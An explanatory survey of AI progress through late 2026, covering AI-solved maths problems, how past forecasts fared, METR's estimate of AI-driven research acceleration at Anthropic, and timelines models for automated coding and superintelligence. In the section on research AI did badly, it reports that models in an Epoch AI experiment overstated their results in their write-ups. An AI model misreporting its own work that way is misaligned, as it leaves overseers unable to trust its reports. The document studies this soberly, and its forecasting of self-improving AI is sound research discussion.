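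*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that by the start of December, AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. djbinder sees no precedent for this in the history of science, and finds the closest comparison in what happened to professional Go players after the program AlphaGo overtook them. But Go players can keep competing with each other however strong the machines become, whereas a theorem can be proved for the first time only once.

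### One discipline so far

A transformation has clearly begun for mathematicians. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected their first responses to the October release. Tim Santens had thought the zeta function result "complete science fiction" and now expected research mathematics to need a massive transformation. Roman Sauer found one of his own favourite tricks in the solutions to two unrelated problems.

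Very little has changed outside mathematics yet. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical implications of the October results. One of them is a faster Fourier transform, which phones and medical scanners use constantly to split signals into their frequencies. The old method takes a number of steps proportional to *n* log *n*. The new one lowers the exponent on the logarithm from 1 to about 0.9999999999999, which saves less than one part in a trillion for any realistic *n*. The result on zeta zeros removes the randomness from some tests for prime numbers, but Leech and colleagues note that the randomized versions were already fast.

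Aaronson thinks it is a mistake to dwell on this. Mathematical ideas eventually reach the rest of science and technology, and Aaronson has no doubt that people who understood all 372 papers could do useful things with them. Understanding is therefore the bottleneck, unless AI also takes over the understanding and the applications.

The ability to write proofs may matter sooner than the theorems do. A programmer can state formally that a piece of software lacks a certain kind of flaw, and a system like Lean can check a proof of that statement. The Institute for Progress wrote in 2025 that proving the security of all the software in critical infrastructure would be horrifically expensive, but that better models might suddenly make it affordable. A model that can produce millions of lines of valid Lean brings that much closer. Even then, the Institute expects slow government purchasing to delay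 the improved software, so the third predictor would hold back what the second had made possible.

How far the ability extends beyond mathematics is an open question. In *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported that Alpöge believes the proof is "one dawn across science of something far greater." Williams considers the possibility that this kind of intelligence does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and code, and that models able to solve the hardest problems may still struggle to plan a wedding. Judged by the three predictors, Williams's possibility looks more likely for now, since wedding plans can't be tested over and over to see which one works. But Williams also points out that improving AI models is itself partly a mathematical problem. If mathematical ability speeds up AI research, the better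 AI that results could change other disciplines even if nobody applies the new mathematics to them directly.

### What AI researchers expected in 2023

In the autumn of 2023, AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or journals. The survey covered 39 tasks, and each respondent saw only a few. Some respondents estimated the year by which a task would have a given chance of being feasible, while others estimated the chance that it would be feasible by a given year. AI Impacts combined the two kinds of estimate. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the system within a year if it chose to, so the forecasts don't cover how an ability would spread once it existed.

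The dates below are those by which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance.

| Task | Forecast in 2023 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build a website that processes payments, from scratch | by 2028 | Feasible |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | about 2040 | Not yet feasible |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | about 2045 | Done in 2026 |
| Solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium problem | about 2050 | Done in 2026 |

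The researchers were off by about two decades on mathematics. They ranked four of the six possible pairs of the four tasks correctly, and in the other two they put the wiring ahead of mathematics. Respondents seem to have ranked tasks by how exceptional a person must be to do them, since there are many electricians and very few people who could solve a Millennium problem. Ranking by the three predictors would have put both pairs in the right order, because no robot can practise on a million houses, and an inspector takes longer to approve the wiring in one house than a computer takes to check most proofs.

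Mathematicians and professional forecasters did little better, even much later. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, according to Williams. The Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, whether another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, and they gave it a 10% chance. Events with a 10% chance do happen, so this miss alone is only weak evidence of poor forecasting.

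In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts came closer but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though only slightly. Someone who expected what they promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

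### How AI 2027 has fared

One detailed forecast erred in the other direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described month by month how AI might reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened. They estimated the pace of progress on each one, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted. Their overall estimate in February 2026 was about 0.65, and a preliminary update in July raised it to about 0.75.

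In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 0.75 times the pace, it would happen from about August 2027 to December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected it later still, from mid-2028 to mid-2030, because they thought growth in computing power and research staff would slow.

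The overall figure combines very different results. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI repairs faults in real software, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, above the forecast of $18 billion. The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged. The mean over individual predictions was already 0.75 in February, though Lifland and Kokotajlo consider it a worse guide than their averages over categories.

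The scenario was more accurate about the order of events than about their dates. For mid-2025, it described AI assistants that could order a meal but would struggle to find many users, while more specialised agents were beginning to change coding and research. Lifland and Kokotajlo judge both parts largely correct. The contrast fits the predictors, since a coding agent can run tests on its own work, while a customer discovers a mistaken meal order only when the food arrives.

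### Getting the order right and the dates wrong

If every ability arrives late by the same factor, the order stays the same. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 expects one ability in three years and another in five. If both progress at 0.65 times the expected pace, they arrive after 4.6 and 7.7 years, still in the expected order. But if the first progresses at half the expected pace and the second is on schedule, they arrive after six and five years, and the order reverses. The 2023 survey got the order wrong in this second way, because mathematics progressed so much faster than forecast that it overtook electrical wiring.

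Errors about order and errors about dates matter to different people. A funder choosing between preparing to automate safety research and laying the groundwork for a treaty mainly needs to know which transformation comes first, and can tolerate a delay that affects both. A correct order is little use to somebody whose project takes nine years if every date is five years too late. The three predictors help the funder more, because they rank fields without giving dates. They are also better at ranking abilities than transformations. Mathematics ranked near the top on all three, and AI became good at it early, but that ability has still had little effect outside universities and AI companies.

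Even assessments of a forecast's accuracy can change quickly. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo listed AI's contribution to the speed of AI research among the measures behind the scenario's schedule. By November, new estimates from METR implied that this measure was five months ahead of schedule (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

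## Automated AI research: what has been measured

The new estimates come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic. It interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

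METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

### How METR measured the acceleration

The public part of the case is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score per model. The index uses item response theory to put models and tests on a common scale, so it can compare models that took different tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, and that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ECI scores. To detect an acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones, then divide the later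 slope by the earlier one. If scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, the acceleration would be 1.9.

METR estimates that Anthropic's progress sped up by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which would mean roughly two years of progress at the old rate in the past year. But the interval reflects only one way of analysing the data. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices give values from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9.

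The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, in which case 1.9 is probably too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than competitors do, in which case Anthropic's scores alone may be the better guide.

The result also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could be read as showing an unchanged rate of progress apart from a single jump, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos. Including the internal models makes that reading much harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Outsiders cannot test those models, and even METR did not have unrestricted access to them.

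Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions covered confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version might not settle the matter. METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, but its analysis of possible bottlenecks was redacted, so outsiders cannot check its reasoning.

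Anthropic's estimate was similar. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

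The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to establish the month in which a company passes 2.

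### Faster staff and faster progress

Doubling what researchers get done is a much smaller change than doubling the rate at which models improve. Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines staff as having a 4x uplift if their company would be equally happy for them to keep their AI tools or to lose them all and do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. A 4x uplift is more valuable than four times as many employees, because a team of 40 rarely gets four times as much done as a team of 10.

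Researchers also need computing power to find out which of their ideas work. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has proposed a rough formula:

speed of research = (labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

If AI gives the staff an uplift of 2x while computing power stays the same, research goes 2^0.55 = 1.46 times as fast, because the staff have twice as many ideas ready to test but no more machines to test them on. Kwa (2026) calculates that doubling the speed of research requires an uplift of about 3.5x.

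Even that would not double the rate at which models improve. This research gets more ability out of the same computing power, but models also improve because companies train them with more of it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, therefore adds a second step. If better methods and larger training runs normally contribute half of progress each, and AI speeds up only the methods, then an uplift of 2x makes overall progress 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.46 = 1.23 times as fast. The table applies both steps to larger uplifts.

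| Staff uplift | Progress in methods | Overall progress |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2x | 1.46x | 1.23x |
| 4x | 2.14x | 1.57x |
| 7.4x | 3.0x | 2.0x |
| 12x | 3.9x | 2.5x |

Cotra gives labour and computing power equal weight, allows for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up is due to AI, and finds that doubling overall progress needs an uplift of about 4x to 9x. The requirement grows over time because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, and keeping the new pace then takes more and more labour. Cotra's best guess for the uplift needed today is around 10x, and Anthropic's staff informally report about 12x. The two figures are surprisingly close, but Cotra stresses that the 10x estimate could be much too high or too low, and people are poor judges of their own uplift.

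### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. 80% of the additional 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI would account for a speed-up of about 1.7x, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. METR thinks other causes mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration. Cotra notes that the reasons for crediting AI are redacted, so the 80% guess is harder to assess than the acceleration itself.

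The most specific challenge to it concerns computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power. If Anthropic increased theirs in proportion to the productivity gain, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%.

Greenblatt's formula shows how this can happen. If labour and computing power both double, research goes twice as fast. Labour alone would have raised the speed from 1 to 1.46, which is 46% of the gain. But labour's share depends on which input is counted first. Computing power alone would have raised the speed to 1.37, and the extra labour would then account for the remaining 63%. The gain from each input depends partly on the other, so no single percentage is correct. It is safer to ask what would have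 happened without the AI tools. If Anthropic would then have bought fewer machines for experiments, some of the effect of those machines is also due to AI.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that labour has already brought a speed-up of about 2x without being held back by a shortage of computing power. In Davidson's view, this rules out the strongest claims by economists that such a shortage would stop AI from accelerating research, though a shortage could still appear later. But if the supply of computing power grew along with the speed-up, the past year was a weaker test of those claims than Davidson takes it to be.

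### What the companies report

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents finished real research tasks that staff gave them. Naam found in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the length of task the agents finished 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. An average success rate can hide large differences between kinds of task. Suppose agents finished 80% of one kind and 25% of another, and a project needed one task of each kind. If the chances were independent, an agent would finish both only 20% of the time.

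OpenAI's tasks come from actual research, which makes them more relevant than most tests. But staff chose which tasks to hand over, and they presumably learn from experience what an agent can do. If they then keep the tasks they expect it to fail, the success rate will rise even if the agents haven't improved. The success rate will understate any improvement if staff start handing over harder tasks instead.

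Naam uses OpenAI's data to criticise METR's popular "time horizon" measure. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given probability. At 80% success, Naam finds that horizons projected from METR's tests are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those inside Google. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because the projections are Naam's estimates from general capability scores, not METR's measurements of the same models, but a gap that large is still hard to dismiss. Work inside a company is messier than a test, and an agent may fail because it doesn't know something that every employee knows.

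Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and a model could easily misjudge who led a piece of work. Even if the 26% is right, it can't be converted directly into a speedup. If Claude had done that part instantly and helped with nothing else, staff would have got through their work 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. In practice, Claude takes some time and also helps with much of the other 74%.

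Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI wrote much of it, but said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa, a METR researcher, calculated that the increase might imply an uplift of √8 = 2.83x, using the simplest economic model and assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the result.

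That result hardly depends on whether more code can make up for less of other work. If it mostly can't, researchers spend less time coding and more on other work. AI must then have made coding about 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times as much code, and the uplift is 2.75x. If code is a good substitute for other work, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so AI need only have made it 4.2 times as fast, and the uplift is 3.07x.

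The quality of the code matters more. AI may use more lines than a person for the same job, or write programs that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. In an early-2025 experiment, METR found that developers using AI added perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 2.6. After correcting for this, and for AI helping less with the code that matters most, Kwa gets an uplift of about 1.8x to 2.1x. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5x, which in the example above would speed up overall progress by only about a third. METR's later estimate of the effect on capability scores is considerably higher. Better models since the spring and help with work other than coding, which Kwa left out, could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

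### Asking staff, and testing them

Staff surveys give higher figures. The median employee in Anthropic's March 2026 survey reported that AI had quadrupled their output. Redwood Research thought a 4x uplift very unlikely at the time. METR (2026) also criticized the small sample, coarse questions and poor framing of an earlier survey, which Anthropic had cited as evidence that its models posed little risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer in that survey as a "no".

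People can be wrong even about whether AI helps them. In METR's early-2025 experiment, experienced developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Their inexperience with the tools was part of the reason, and that hardly applies to Anthropic's staff now. Still, an informal report of 12x from people who like their tools is weak evidence for that figure.

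Random assignment avoids this problem. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model further training) run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or an older model, Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8x speed-up.

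Since both groups had AI, the experiment measures the gain from a better model, not the total gain from using AI. Nearly doubling the speed of a task with one model upgrade would be a very large effect if it held generally, but this was a single task with an unusually clear goal. It also gave faster feedback than most research decisions do, because participants could time the script to see whether a change had worked.

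### Research that AI did badly

The poor results come mainly from experiments in which AI had to decide what was worth trying. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, from October 2026, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Each model could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. Neither succeeded, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models came closer without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

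The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Epoch AI chose a method that had worked, but most ideas human researchers try do not work. A human team with the same budget and no knowledge of the answer might also have failed. The overstated write-ups are harder to excuse, because a laboratory that relied on such agents would need people to check their work.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested agents on two research questions that other researchers had already worked on but not published, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves. The researchers who had worked on the questions then judged the results and rejected both. Two questions is a very small sample, and the judges may have favored their own approaches, but Epoch AI also found that agents were competent at engineering and inadequate at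 research.

These failures are compatible with the acceleration at Anthropic. If engineering takes most of a researcher's time, AI can save much of that time while people still choose the questions. Suppose engineering takes 80% of the time and AI makes it ten times as fast. All the work together then takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, a speedup of about 3.6x. Even if engineering took no time, the speedup could not exceed 5x, because the other 20% would take as long as before.

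They are harder to reconcile with Cotra's 10x. A tenfold speedup means removing nine tenths of the time that research used to take, and engineering probably never took that much. AI would therefore also have to speed up choosing experiments and interpreting results, and there are some signs that it does. Anthropic tested Claude at difficult points in real research sessions, where a person had to decide on the next step. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. However, choosing a sensible next step is easier than devising a whole line of research, and a person had already brought each session to that point.

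### Why the abilities are getting harder to measure

METR's time horizons once gave a fairly clear picture of progress. METR recorded how long people took to complete a set of tasks, had models attempt the same tasks, and found the task length at which a model succeeded half the time. Until recently, this length was doubling about every four months. By early 2026, models could do so many of the tasks that the method was becoming unreliable. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of them it had only guessed how long a person would need.

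Equal proportional increases in time horizon also do not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizon can double at a steady rate even when the underlying ability starts improving faster or slower.

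In November, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its set, as described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models continued to improve exponentially on some abilities but were weaker on tasks that required judgement. In one task, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

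The capability index that METR used at Anthropic has a similar limitation. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several public measures and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can quickly check the answers. It found no comparable acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test that models take without external tools, although it had too little earlier data to be confident. A doubling on well-specified tasks could therefore coincide with much slower improvement in choosing what to research.

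Better tests of that ability would be slow and expensive. An expert has to read every proposed experiment and may need to run it to find out whether it was any good. At the pace METR found, a model's time horizon could grow by a fifth in the month it takes to time a person on a month-long task.

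## Automated AI research: when and how fast it is forecast

Forecasters still have to extrapolate from these measures. The most detailed attempt is the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation that runs many times with different estimates of its inputs to produce a spread of dates. The group, which also wrote *AI 2027*, bases some inputs on data and says the rest are intuitive guesses.

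### Coding, then judgement, then self-improvement

The model's first stage ends with the Automated Coder (AC), AI good enough at coding that a leading company would rather give up its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. The December 2025 version forecast when the AC would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizons to a length at which the forecasters guessed AI could do all of a company's coding. The stage is shorter if computing power and research staff keep growing quickly, if AI already speeds up the research, and if each doubling of the time horizon comes more easily than the one before.

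An AC can carry out any experiment someone describes to it, but it may be poor at deciding which experiments to run and what to learn from them. AI Futures Project calls this skill "research taste". The second stage lasts until AI matches the best human researcher's research taste, becoming a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and making human researchers unnecessary. How long that takes depends on how good AI's research taste is when coding is automated, how quickly it improves, and how much automated coding speeds up research before computing power runs short.

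In the third stage, AI improves itself without people. The model has two milestones in this stage that go beyond research. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence exceeds the best people by twice as much as they exceed the median professional. The model converts AI research ability into general ability very roughly, so its dates for these two milestones are less reliable than its date for the SAR.

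### The condition for a fast takeoff

Some simulated takeoffs last months. Others stall, and AI then reaches superintelligence only once companies have more computing power. The difference depends mostly on how quickly AI's judgement improves compared with how quickly research gets harder. Better judgement makes each experiment yield more, but as the easy discoveries run out, each further gain in ability takes more research. If judgement improves fast enough to more than offset the growing difficulty, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time than the last, even with no extra computing power and no further help from coding.

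Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, which is roughly what *AI 2027* assumed. Five doublings then take about 17 months, and even an endless series would take only 20 months in total. In reality, the series would stop at whatever limits intelligence has. If each doubling instead takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, five take nearly four years, and the tenth alone takes more than two and a half years.

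With Eli Lifland's December 2025 inputs, the median ratio was 1.2, so better judgement alone would not bring a fast takeoff in the typical run. Doublings got faster in 38% of runs, and in 17% they did so at least as steeply as in *AI 2027*. A growing supply of computing power can still speed up a slow takeoff. After adjusting for factors outside the model, such as AI that helps to design and make chips, Lifland put the chance of going from an AC to superintelligence at 30% within one year and 60% within three.

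These percentages depend heavily on how quickly AI's research judgement improves, and there was very little direct evidence about that. AI Futures Project estimated the rate of improvement from how fast AI had passed through the human range on other measures. By August 2026, P-Zero Research had preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research-judgement tasks with checkable answers. Lifland raised the estimate slightly in response. Daniel Kokotajlo has said that the model's forecasts of takeoff speed deserve less trust than its forecasts of dates, which don't deserve much trust either.

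The forecasters also found that they had left out a delay. A better training method doesn't help until the company uses it to train a new model, which takes time. Adding this delay in August made the very fast takeoffs less likely. AI Futures Project says there may be similar delays it hasn't thought of. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, allowed for them by assuming, with 25% probability, that the step from AC to TED-AI takes at least six months regardless of the simulation's result.

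### The uplift calculation of August 2026

It is hard to forecast when the AC will arrive from time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an AC would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore added two other methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates the uplift that company's software engineers get from AI.

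Their simplest version needs three numbers. An uplift of 1x means no help at all, so the quantity that grows is uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's estimates were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling of (uplift − 1) every five months, and an uplift of 20x at the AC. The quantity therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

log2(19) × 5 months = 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months.

Counting from August 2026, the AC arrives in May 2028. Changing one number at a time shows which of the guesses matter.

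| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | AC arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| AC needs an uplift of 32x | September 2028 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 4x | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04x | April 2030 |

The threshold has little effect on the forecast. Using 32x, the median in the full model, adds less than four months. The present uplift has a large effect, and people disagree about it more than any other number. Anthropic's staff reported 4x in the spring, while the low end of a METR study was 1.04x. METR considered that study biased downwards because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

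The doubling time comes from staff surveys too. Reported uplift at Anthropic went from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which is 3.6 doublings of (uplift − 1), or one every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the model in use at the end of that period, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo raised it further to five months, partly in deference to colleagues. If staff always overstate (uplift − 1) by the same factor, the doubling time still comes out right. But the two surveys are a poor basis for a trend because they differ so much. The earlier one took the median answer among people selected for heavy use of Claude Code, while the later figure is a geometric mean.

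A reader of the post raised the more basic objection that no amount of speed-up for human engineers shows that AI can replace them. A 20x uplift could mean that AI does 95% of the work and a company still needs engineers for the other 5%. The full model avoids this problem by assuming that at some level of capability AI can do every coding task. That seems likely eventually, but the uplift data can't show when.

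In the full model, the doubling time also shrinks as the AC approaches. Kokotajlo's final median for the AC was November 2027, half a year earlier than in the simple calculation. Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland, who helps build the model, still had a wide range, from June 2027 at the 10th percentile to October 2070 at the 90th.

Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date. But one person guessed the inputs for all three, including the level each would have to reach, so the agreement is less reassuring than it seems. The AI Futures Project concedes that its members may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

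### A year of revisions

With Lifland's inputs, the December 2025 model put a milestone slightly beyond the AC about five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. Roughly two of those years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The older model had overlooked that progress gets harder to make, and a bug had also inflated the early speed-up.

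At that point Kokotajlo's median for the AC was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. By April they were mid-2028 and mid-2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Time horizons had kept growing rapidly with new models, and the two forecasters cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon that an AC would need from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months if the doubling time stays at four months. So roughly a third of Kokotajlo's revision came from his new judgment of what an AC would need, rather than from measured progress.

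Both medians moved about another half-year earlier in August, though the forecasters said that little had changed. Less than three months later, METR published its estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic.

In August Kokotajlo, the forecaster with the shortest timelines, gave a SAR only a 50% chance before 2029. In the post of 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all thought that a SAR would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development substantially. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%, depending on the author. They named METR's report as the biggest reason for the change, because it implied a 1.7x speed-up from AI. When the forecasters recreated the trend in *AI 2027* with their model, the trend reached that speed-up only around April 2027, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). Even Kokotajlo's version of the August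 model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

They then forecast the SAR in several ways.

| Method | Median or central date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Research judgement improves at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
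| Share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Uplift reported by Anthropic's staff | Mid-2028 |

The extrapolation of research judgement is stronger evidence than the others, because it assumes no further acceleration and still gives a date in 2027. The February date is the most fragile. To get it, the forecasters kept only the simulated histories that matched the November speed-up and looked at what happened next in them. With Kokotajlo's inputs, this discards more than 96% of the runs. When so few runs fit the facts, the most likely explanation is a fault in the model, and the runs that do fit may do so for the wrong reasons. Requiring the runs to also match a 1.2x speed-up in May gives later dates, because those runs accelerate less steeply. The methods are also not independent, since nearly all of them use data from the same company.

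The authors tested different inputs and structures to find out what went wrong, but reached no strong conclusion. One of their extrapolations fits the numbers only if each extra point of capability has recently added more uplift than earlier points did, so the model probably underestimated how much nearly automated coding would help. This weakens the case for the December version's later dates, which came partly from assuming that AI helps less before coding is fully automated.

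### Objections to the November forecast

Others moved in the same direction that month. Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, implies superintelligence within a year. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, had recently thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but now expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the probability of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thought that many of these people were catching up on evidence they should have acted on months earlier, and that some were now overshooting.

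Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the last step of the forecast, where the AI Futures Model treats the move from a SAR to TED-AI as one more piece of AI research. People with long timelines usually dispute this step, because AI may need data from medicine, law or management that no amount of AI research can produce. METR studied only progress towards automating AI research, so somebody who in October expected AI to stall outside its own field had no reason to change their mind in November. This objection seems right, and it applies to the 35 to 65% for TED-AI far more than to the forecast of a SAR.

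Tadepalli also doubts the reported uplift. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic ought to prefer losing 91% of its computing power for experiments, or 98% of its researchers, to losing its best AI models. OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question. The median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its people, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. In Greenblatt's formula, losing 30% of the computing power slows research to 0.7^0.45 = 85% of its speed, and making each researcher about 1.3 times as fast would offset that.

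The calculation is sound, but the question compared new AI with older AI. GPT-5.2 presumably helped too, so the total uplift at OpenAI must be higher than 1.3x, though it could still be far below 7x.

Google's recovery is another reason to doubt that help from AI already decides who leads. Its newest released models have roughly caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, although its internal results on automated research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If help from AI were already decisive, Google should have fallen further behind. Tadepalli concedes that the companies' unreleased models may still be some distance apart.

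Naam offers evidence against the view that the world is running ahead of *AI 2027*. At 80% success, AI in the scenario completes tasks more than 100 times as long as those actual AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. Closing that gap would take nearly seven doublings, or more than two years even at one doubling every four months. AI could perhaps be five months early in speeding up research and two years late in working alone, since a researcher with many fast assistants doesn't need any of them to work unsupervised for a month. But a SAR does need to work alone, so Naam's measure may be a better guide to when one will arrive.

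### METR's simpler model

METR published a slower forecast nine months before its report on Anthropic. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa cut the AI Futures Model's 33 inputs to eight, partly because one input, which governs whether the growth of time horizons speeds up, could move the model's AC forecast from 2028 to 2049.

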